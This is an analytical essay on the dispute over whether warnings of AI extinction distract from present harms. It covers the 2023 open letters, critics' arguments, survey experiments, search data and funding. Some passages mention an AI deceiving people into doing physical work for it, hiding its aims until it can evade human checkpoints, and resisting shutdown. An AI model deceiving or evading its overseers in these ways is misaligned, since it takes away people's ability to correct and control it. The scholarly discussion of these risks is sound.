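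In his review of 2026, Salvaggio calls it "the year of rogue AI that wasn't". That is fair if "rogue" means a machine that escapes human control and causes mass death. It is misleading if readers conclude that the warnings about capable agents did not come true, because people directed such agents at real organisations in the autumn's attacks. Salvaggio's own argument about agents involves both AI ethics and AI safety. He worries about governments using agents to decide who gets benefits, where errors could build up unnoticed until a retiree wrongly loses an income. AI ethics researchers study this kind of harm, and part of its cause would be a system whose actions people struggle to interrupt or trace, which is a central concern of AI safety.

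The claim that AI will cause human extinction is still speculative, since it rests on arguments about systems more capable than any in use. For most other risks, whether the label "speculative" is accurate depends on the evidence available at the time, and for AI-assisted attacks the label was outdated within a few months.

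## The argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

The distraction argument reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when two statements about the dangers of AI gathered thousands of signatures and prominent AI ethics researchers attacked both. Crawford and Calo had complained about speculation in general in 2016, but the 2023 critics were responding to specific texts, whose signatories included executives of companies building the technology.

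### The exchange of 2023

The argument began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival. Nearly 32,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They questioned whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. They also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

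"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the first source cited in the Future of Life Institute's open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" for the claim that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". Its authors did not welcome the citation. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four and by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and benefited the institute's supporters, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She said that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege that some people did not have.

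Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with the call for watermarks but objected that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for artists, gig workers and immigrants under digital surveillance.

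The charge that the signatories addressed no ongoing harm is overstated. They ignored data workers and artists, but they raised propaganda and job losses and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. The two texts differ more over the main danger than over remedies.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the statement listed no other concerns about AI. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

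Calo responded much as he had in 2016. If AI threatens humanity, he said, it does so by worsening inequality, degrading information and exploiting natural resources. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) quote him and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thought that focusing on existential threats implies that other harms "are not happening or are ...".

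In June the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar* that they called stories about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. In August Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, Gebru's colleague at the Distributed AI Research Institute, published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*. Their examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They also accused AI companies of supporting their predictions with papers that looked scientific but had not passed peer review, and of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

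These texts mix several claims. A critic may mean that attention is scarce, that companies gain from talk of extinction, that such talk lets them escape blame, or that it comes from a discredited ideology. Each claim needs its own premises, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Scarce attention and money

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the fullest statement of the argument that time and money are too scarce to address every risk. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics cannot study every danger, and funders have to choose what to support. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, less time and money will be left for addressing biased decisions, privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and the other three are academics in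 Montreal, so the argument does not come only from the industry's opponents.

It depends on three premises:

1. The supply of attention and money for AI's risks is roughly fixed.
2. What goes to extinction would otherwise go to present harms.
3. It would do more good there.

Häggström questions whether attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms. Interest in extinction might make people care more about AI's effects in general, and some of that interest could spill over to present harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 100 articles a year about the risks of AI, and 60 concern present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, they print 150, of which 45 percent, or about 68, concern present harms. The number of articles on present harms has risen even though their share has fallen. Survey experiments and attention data can help to show whether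 this happens in practice.

Richards and colleagues make a narrower point that is better supported. A law that restricts the release of model weights or training data might make an uncontrollable AI less likely, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. That conflict would exist even if legislators had unlimited time. But this is an objection to a particular rule, and they also expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command.

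Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may weaken work on known risks but that "the converse is not true". This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, because a regulator can't spend the same hour on both biased hiring software and extinction risk. Their claim holds only if work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction. They believe it often does, for example when researchers learn to detect manipulation by AI systems.

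The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If extinction is a fantasy, attention to it is wasted, but if it is likely, calling it a distraction makes no sense. Häggström therefore thinks the core issue is whether the risk is real, and complains that AI ethics researchers who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

Richards and colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but they think people would have many chances to stop it. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, and would need humans until mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction all ran automatically. Until then, they argue, a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive, and people could intervene at each large step towards that level of automation.

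Häggström's essay replies that a system without robots could persuade or deceive people into doing physical work for it, and that a system that hid its aims until it was strong enough would give no warning at the checkpoints. Richards and colleagues anticipate the point about persuasion and recommend working on the manipulation that AI already makes possible. This is a sensible precaution, but in recommending it they concede that physical dependence alone does not guarantee safety. Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), treat the distraction argument and the checkpoints argument as separate. They are logically separate, but the distraction argument is much weaker without the checkpoints argument or some other reason to think that extinction is unlikely.

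Price argues that even a low probability would not be enough to dismiss the risk, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, engineers had warned that cold weather could disable its seals. NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit. Even at those odds, the expected number of deaths would be 800.

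Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, then any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. This criticism applies to people who see extinction that way, but not to someone who counts only people now alive, since eight billion deaths are a finite number. Price adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

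Price's principle is a stronger reply to *Nature* than to Richards and colleagues. The editors wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, and Price calls their dismissal "little short of reckless" because they lacked the expertise to rule the danger out. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority. A principle about when to take a risk seriously does not determine how much to spend on it, which also depends on what the money can achieve. Sætra and Danaher point out that an organisation can acknowledge a risk and still decide to tolerate it for now. They note that US intelligence analysts had listed "runaway AI" among existential risks in 2021, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war, without dropping other concerns.

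### What AI companies gain

Other critics say extinction gets so much attention because AI companies benefit from it. A company that says its product could end humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI policy, called the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

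The accusation has some support. Even Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk and kept racing to build more powerful systems. He says they give "at least lip service" to safety.

But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Vaccine manufacturers gain when people fear a disease, and the disease may still be deadly. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, except where those motives affect the credibility of their advice. Altman's do, because he has a stake in what investors believe about OpenAI's products, so someone who has only his word for the danger should discount it. The arguments that Bostrom and others published before OpenAI existed do not depend on his word, and the argument about checkpoints could be wrong whatever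 he says. Swoboda and colleagues treat the critics similarly, reconstructing their arguments and testing the reasoning regardless of who put it forward.

People in the industry also have different interests. A pause would have hurt OpenAI's business by stopping it from training its next model, so the call for one is hard to explain as advertising. The investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly argued that fears of AI were excessive and that regulation threatened progress. Andreessen has money at stake too, so if that is a reason to discount Altman's warnings, it is equally a reason to discount Andreessen's reassurances.

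Critics also disagree about what the companies want. *Nature*'s editors feared weaker regulation, while others suspect that large companies want rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Either outcome may suit some company, but government inaction would support the first suspicion and count against the second. The record of lobbying and legislation is better evidence for judging both suspicions than the wording of an open letter.

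In its broadest form, the accusation is almost impossible to refute. Salvaggio quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who argues that even Hinton and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned of extinction, strengthen the companies, because their warnings make the technology look impressive just before the companies sell shares to the public. Roy may be right about the effect, but if warnings from executives and from people who left in protest both count as marketing, no warning could count as sincere evidence of danger.

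### Who takes the blame

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues also objected to language that exaggerates what AI systems can do and treats them like people. They wrote that such language "misattributes agency", and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". If the public believes that a model went rogue, people may focus on the model's motives and forget to ask who tested it.

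In September 2026, Moskovitz (2026) reposted part of a *WIRED* interview in which a critic of the industry asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" The critic said that after a collapse, people ask who built the bridge so badly and whether the builder had the necessary permits, not whether the bridge was sentient.

The argument assumes that describing a system as an agent makes people hold its makers less responsible. But in many countries, owners are liable when their dogs bite, even though dogs act on their own impulses. The pause letter's signatories also held developers responsible, addressing their demands to laboratories and asking for liability for the harm AI causes. A company that has publicly warned that its models may escape control would also find it hard to argue in court that an escape was unforeseeable.

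Research on why models deceive people or resist shutdown can help show what their developers should have done, just as engineers investigating a bridge failure study how the steel aged and how the bridge moved in the wind to learn what the builder should have done. Gebru and colleagues have a stronger case when a company announces that its model misbehaved but doesn't say who connected it to a live network. Readers should then ask about the staff and the company's rules.

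The bridge comparison also supports requiring approval in advance, which may be more than its author intended and is close to what many AI safety researchers want. Builders need permits before construction starts because compensation after a collapse does not bring back the dead. If the danger of extinction is real, liability alone cannot deal with it, because nobody would be left to sue.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

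The most hostile version concerns the origins of AI safety. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a system that would match or exceed people at most tasks, descends from twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
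| Extropianism | An optimistic form of transhumanism from the late 1980s and 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon improve so fast that it transforms the world |
| Cosmism | Intelligent life should remake itself and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | An online community, formed around Yudkowsky's essays, that tries to reason without bias |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can |
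| Longtermism | What happens to future generations matters enormously today |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of engineering better humans. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. The movements promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and both make building the right superintelligence seem the most important task. Gebru and Torres conclude that this outlook leads developers to build systems that harm marginalised people and to escape accountability by talking about benefits for humanity.

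Eugenics had already come up in 2023, when the pause letter's signatories listed it in a footnote among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had stopped. Gebru, Bender and colleagues objected that eugenics has done real harm and still exists. The critics were right that "potentially" fits badly, but the signatories were plainly citing eugenics as something people were right to stop.

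The history matters to the distraction argument only if it shows that concern about extinction is mistaken or biased. Häggström calls this use of history "grievance archaeology". An idea's origins may explain why people hold it, but they do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, a statistical method that researchers now use to measure racial bias, and nobody dismisses those measurements because of him.

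Concern about extinction does not require any of the seven ideologies either. Longtermists want to prevent extinction partly because it would rule out vast numbers of future lives, but someone who cares only about people now alive has enough reason to prevent it because it would kill them all. Häggström used to rely on longtermist arguments and still considers them valid, but he now avoids them in public debate because they may lead critics to think the danger is remote.

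Torres also argues that AI safety researchers who call for a slowdown are unreliable allies. Torres expects them to help the companies build a superintelligence once they believe they can control it, and considers the whole project Western and colonial. Häggström used to find it absurd to group AI safety with the people who want to build AI as fast as possible, but he now sees some evidence for doing so in the behaviour of the leading laboratories. Because Torres's argument is a prediction about what people will do, saying that the origins of an idea prove nothing is not an adequate reply.

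"The TESCREAL bundle" also contains an argument that does not depend on history. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can test a system built for a defined task against that task, but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They therefore advise researchers to build systems with limited purposes. Many AI safety researchers would agree that such a general system cannot be properly tested, and the pause letter's signatories complained of "unpredictable black-box models" for a similar reason. The argument treats artificial general intelligence as a danger, which fits poorly with the claim that worrying about its dangers is a distraction.

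### Whether extinction matters more than bias

Some people in AI safety argue instead that catastrophic risk matters more than present harms. In 2023, the news programme Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about harms such as biometric surveillance, and he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* the same year that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

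Hinton's sentence continued, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting those fourteen words maliciously. The shortened quotation has kept circulating, and *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, ends it at the same place. The missing words change what Hinton was recommending, because they show that he ranked the two threats without asking anyone to neglect the lesser one.

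Tegmark's reply is harder to defend. Surveillance will not matter to anyone if everyone is dead, but if the probability of extinction is 10 percent, then in the other 90 percent of cases people go on living with surveillance and discrimination. Tegmark would also need to show that work on extinction risk can reduce it. If nobody knows what to do about a problem, the next million dollars may be better spent elsewhere, even if that problem is the worst in the world.

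Silva and Oduro respond by asking who decides what counts as a catastrophe. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought presents one kind of person, the white and prosperous man, as if he represented all of humanity. Slavery and colonialism killed and displaced people on an enormous scale, yet if the highest rank is reserved for extinction, harm to Black people counts as less serious because other groups survive. On this view, racism is a catastrophe that has already happened and is still going on.

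This is a strong objection to using "catastrophe" as a synonym for extinction, and to assuming that a harm to one group is automatically minor. It does not show that extinction is unlikely or that it would be less bad, because an event that killed everyone would also kill every Black person. It also doesn't settle how to weigh an unlikely disaster for everyone against an injustice that is certain to affect some people.

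Häggström expected to find both camps telling each other to be quiet. Instead, he found that these demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, with little from AI safety beyond an occasional snide remark. He sides with AI safety himself, and his impression rests on published comments and his own conversations. The AI safety camp also has less need to ask anyone to be quiet, because it has more money and better access to governments.

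### From parrots to catastrophe

The pause letter's signatories used the stochastic parrots paper as evidence that AI is dangerous to humanity. Other people use the phrase to dismiss that danger, on the grounds that a program which only combines words could hardly take over the world. The 2021 paper does not contain this inference, and it needs more than the claim about understanding. Written out in full, it looks like this:

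1. Language models do not understand what they write.
2. A system that does not understand cannot plan, deceive people or pursue a goal effectively.
3. AI can cause a catastrophe only by doing these things.
4. Future AI systems will lack understanding too.
5. Therefore AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

The argument looks convincing only if "understand" changes meaning between the premises. In Bender and Koller's sense, the first premise may be true of models trained only on text, but lacking understanding in that sense doesn't rule out any achievement, including deception, so this definition doesn't support the second premise. If "understand" means tracking facts and applying rules in new situations, the second premise is plausible, but the first is false, given the Othello experiments and the new mathematical proofs.

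The third premise fails even if both of those are true. Richards and colleagues, who doubt that a superintelligence will exterminate humanity, point out that an AI system built into nuclear forces could kill millions by behaving unexpectedly, and that a flawed, less intelligent system is more likely to do so. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows a program on tape. They also mention the Late Devonian period, when plants, which understand nothing, spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. People can also direct a system at a target, as attackers did with AI agents in the autumn of 2026, so the system needs no intent of its own.

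A limit that comes from training only on text need not apply to future systems that learn from images, tools and the results of their own actions.

A weaker argument still holds. A machine that knows the world mainly through descriptions may misjudge physical situations, and a takeover would involve many of them. That is a reason to think this one kind of catastrophe is less likely. How much less likely depends on tests of what AI agents can do, and may change with each new model.

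Refuting the claim that language models are stochastic parrots does not establish that AI poses an existential risk either. In Häggström's outline, the case for existential risk requires that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, that they can do so fairly soon, and that its goals will conflict with human welfare unless developers take great care. A system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence of its ability, but not of what it will try to do when nobody has set it a problem.

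The phrase may also influence how careful people are. Kempt and Lavie warn that someone who knows little about language models and thinks of them as parrots may underestimate them and so be more vulnerable to the risks of using them. They add that the image "might dampen the demand for regulation". On this view, which reverses the distraction argument, the critics' own slogan draws attention away from danger. Kempt and Lavie present this as a possibility and report no survey or experiment. The image could also protect people, because someone who thinks a chatbot is repeating words may check its medical advice. It has not made its inventors complacent, since Gebru and Bender both use it while demanding strict rules for AI companies.

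*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes a related problem, which is that people can appear to agree when they use the same label for different claims. Someone who thinks models are useless and someone who thinks they are dangerous because companies oversell them can both call them parrots, although only the second has much reason to support regulation.

### The critics in 2026

Coxon's warning revived the quarrel in September 2026, when he said in a television interview that humanity might not exist in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He told viewers not to worry about that scenario and argued that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real risks worse. But he defended Coxon against attacks on his character. He thought some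 of what Coxon said was true and some was speculative, and that Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic made him a useful witness to what employees there believe.

On 14 September two left-wing American magazines published opposite views. In *The Intercept*, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In *The Nation*, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Aaronson's 2022 remark that the ethics side was almost all on the left is therefore a poor guide to who now fears catastrophe. In Britain, the science writer Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

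Mitchell and Bender co-wrote the parrot paper but no longer agree about language models. Mitchell has said that whole AI systems are not stochastic parrots, while Bender still opposes the technology on several grounds. In her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender said that AI research and sales dehumanise people, for example by comparing minds to computers and by relying on hidden labour. She asked humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. According to Sætra and Danaher, she had already rejected an alliance with people who worry about extinction in 2023, calling them "not natural allies" and accusing them of "ridiculous distraction tactics".

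Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on AI's harms. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that claims of existential risk are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She said that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws. Duran (2026) introduced her in a November podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, as someone who also doubts that AI's data centres are necessary.

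Gebru's position combines three of the four versions of the distraction argument. Her point about liability does not depend on what AI can do, but her point about capability has held up less well. She contrasts the executives' superintelligent machines with "faulty, unreliable systems", though a system can be both unreliable and very capable. The agents that broke into networks that autumn could fail on most of their targets and still damage the rest.

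## Survey experiments and attention data on the distraction argument

If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, people who have just read such warnings should worry less about bias or job losses than people who have not. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this prediction on 10,800 people.

### Three experiments with headlines

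Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part in more than one experiment. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

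The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. They judged how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it (capability), whether the problem would happen within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it did (impact). The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three measures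 in the third.

The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
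| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, so about one in twenty treatments with no effect will pass by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 27 hypotheses for the second study alone and 69 in total. In 27 independent tests of headlines with no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75 percent. The adjusted P value is higher because it accounts for the number of tests.

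Only one result in the table points towards distraction. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is a weak reason to dismiss the result. A stronger reason for doubt is that the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's coefficient and P value imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points. Its result is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40, and the second study's fall of 0.42 is well outside that range.

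However, everyone in the third study was American, while half the participants in the second were British. Participants in the third study also rated every statement, while those in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A small distraction effect among British readers is still possible.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that an existential harm could end humanity. Some may have used the scale to express general alarm, which would make a change of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

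The article's title is more definite than these results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report "mixed effects on immediate harms" and no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

The design also leaves out the limit on attention that the distraction argument depends on. Participants could rate every risk highly, but a newspaper has limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about bias. The control group, by contrast, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their main test of distraction uses the ratings.

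### Question order and longer reading

A participant in an introductory AI safety course had tried a simpler method on 82 people, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Those asked about safety first did not rate bias as less important, and they gave more support to policies against it, which is the spillover Häggström thought possible.

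The survey is weak evidence. It measured perceived importance, support for policy and support for research funding, in both directions, which makes six comparisons. Only one showed a significant difference, and six independent tests would produce at least one about a quarter of the time even if there were no real effects. With roughly 40 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a moderate distraction effect.

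Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of longer texts than headlines and survey questions, which take a minute or two to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they gave 97 Americans long excerpts from three articles about AI's catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed, and they held developers about as responsible for harm as before.

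The strength of this evidence varies. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions of AI's social effect had shifted than if they had not, but only about three times more probable if opinions on developers' responsibility had stayed the same than if they had changed. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and the questions on responsibility and testing were not the same before and after.

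The main part of the experiment bears on Gebru, Bender and colleagues' complaint that human-like descriptions of AI let companies escape blame. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts described the systems in human terms ("how they think"), and the others did not. The wording made little difference to readers' opinions, including how responsible they held developers. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to such language could have an effect that one session does not have.

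People can change their minds substantially when they hear an argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the subject moved most. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than most people, so the results don't generalize to the public. But if one event can raise concern about extinction that much, experiments that use brief headlines may also understate how much such arguments increase or reduce other concerns.

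### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners on either side need concern to lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. This method forced people to choose between messages, unlike the Zurich ratings.

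Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking does not divide neatly between present and future harms. People tended to find messages about inequality, a central concern of AI ethics, unpersuasive, while messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, ranked higher. The mental health score was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can lower the whole theme's score. Because the method only ranks themes against each other, the lowest-ranked theme may still persuade some people.

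Trippenbach and colleagues want policies that reduce the risk of extinction, and conclude that the way to get them is to campaign on jobs and children. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing, audits and liability rules that also help prevent catastrophes. They admit that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls. Their strategy reverses the distraction argument, because it assumes that extinction cannot hold public attention by itself and must rely on the attention that present harms attract.

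Their search data fit that assumption. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after news coverage of Adam Raine's death. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data a limited proxy, since a burst of curiosity may not last.

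### Searches and followers in 2023

The most detailed search for evidence of distraction that didn't rely on a survey was a post on an effective altruism forum in late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety side than the ethics side. The post covered the months after the pause letter, when any distraction should have been easiest to see.

People searched for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations about as often as before the wave of extinction coverage, or more often. Several critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after it. This is good evidence that the coverage did not silence them, but weaker evidence about attention to the harms they study, because the quarrel may have brought them followers.

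The study then used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a subject normally vary.

| Search subject | Estimated effect of one more unit of interest in extinction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
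| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| Autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The author treated copyright as the one possible exception to the finding of no distraction, but the small effect for "AI ethics" has an interval entirely below zero too. The model also requires that no hidden cause affect both kinds of search, which the author conceded was unrealistic. For example, a court ruling could increase searches for copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news, which would look like distraction in the model.

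The post also covered policy and funding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and privacy, while three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley Park summit concerned extinction and related dangers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so these figures could show only that funding had not collapsed immediately.

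### News coverage

Later studies of the news do not suggest that extinction dominates coverage of AI's risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news outlets in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India. The outlets particularly emphasized socioeconomic and environmental risks, and their priorities differed by country and, in the United States, by political leaning. In a wider sample from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks but ahead of environmental ones.

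The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that the themes' shares of attention changed over time. These shares alone cannot show that coverage of one theme displaced coverage of another.

Industry claims may take up more space in AI coverage than warnings about either extinction or present harms. Research summarised in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* finds that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI and that reporters often take their claims at face value. Sensational stories about extinction also appear, but a day spent rewriting a product announcement leaves a journalist no more time to report on biased hiring software than a day spent on one of those stories.

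Donors have begun to pay for coverage directly. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, pledged to spend $10 million on AI reporting by the end of 2027. Critics have reason to watch which stories the money supports. The pledge alone doesn't show a bias towards stories about extinction, since a reporter could use a grant to cover data workers.

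### Money

Funding data come closer to what critics complain about. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by an organisation that itself funds AI safety, lists 13 funders. Their figures for 2025 total about $566 million, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). They expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026.

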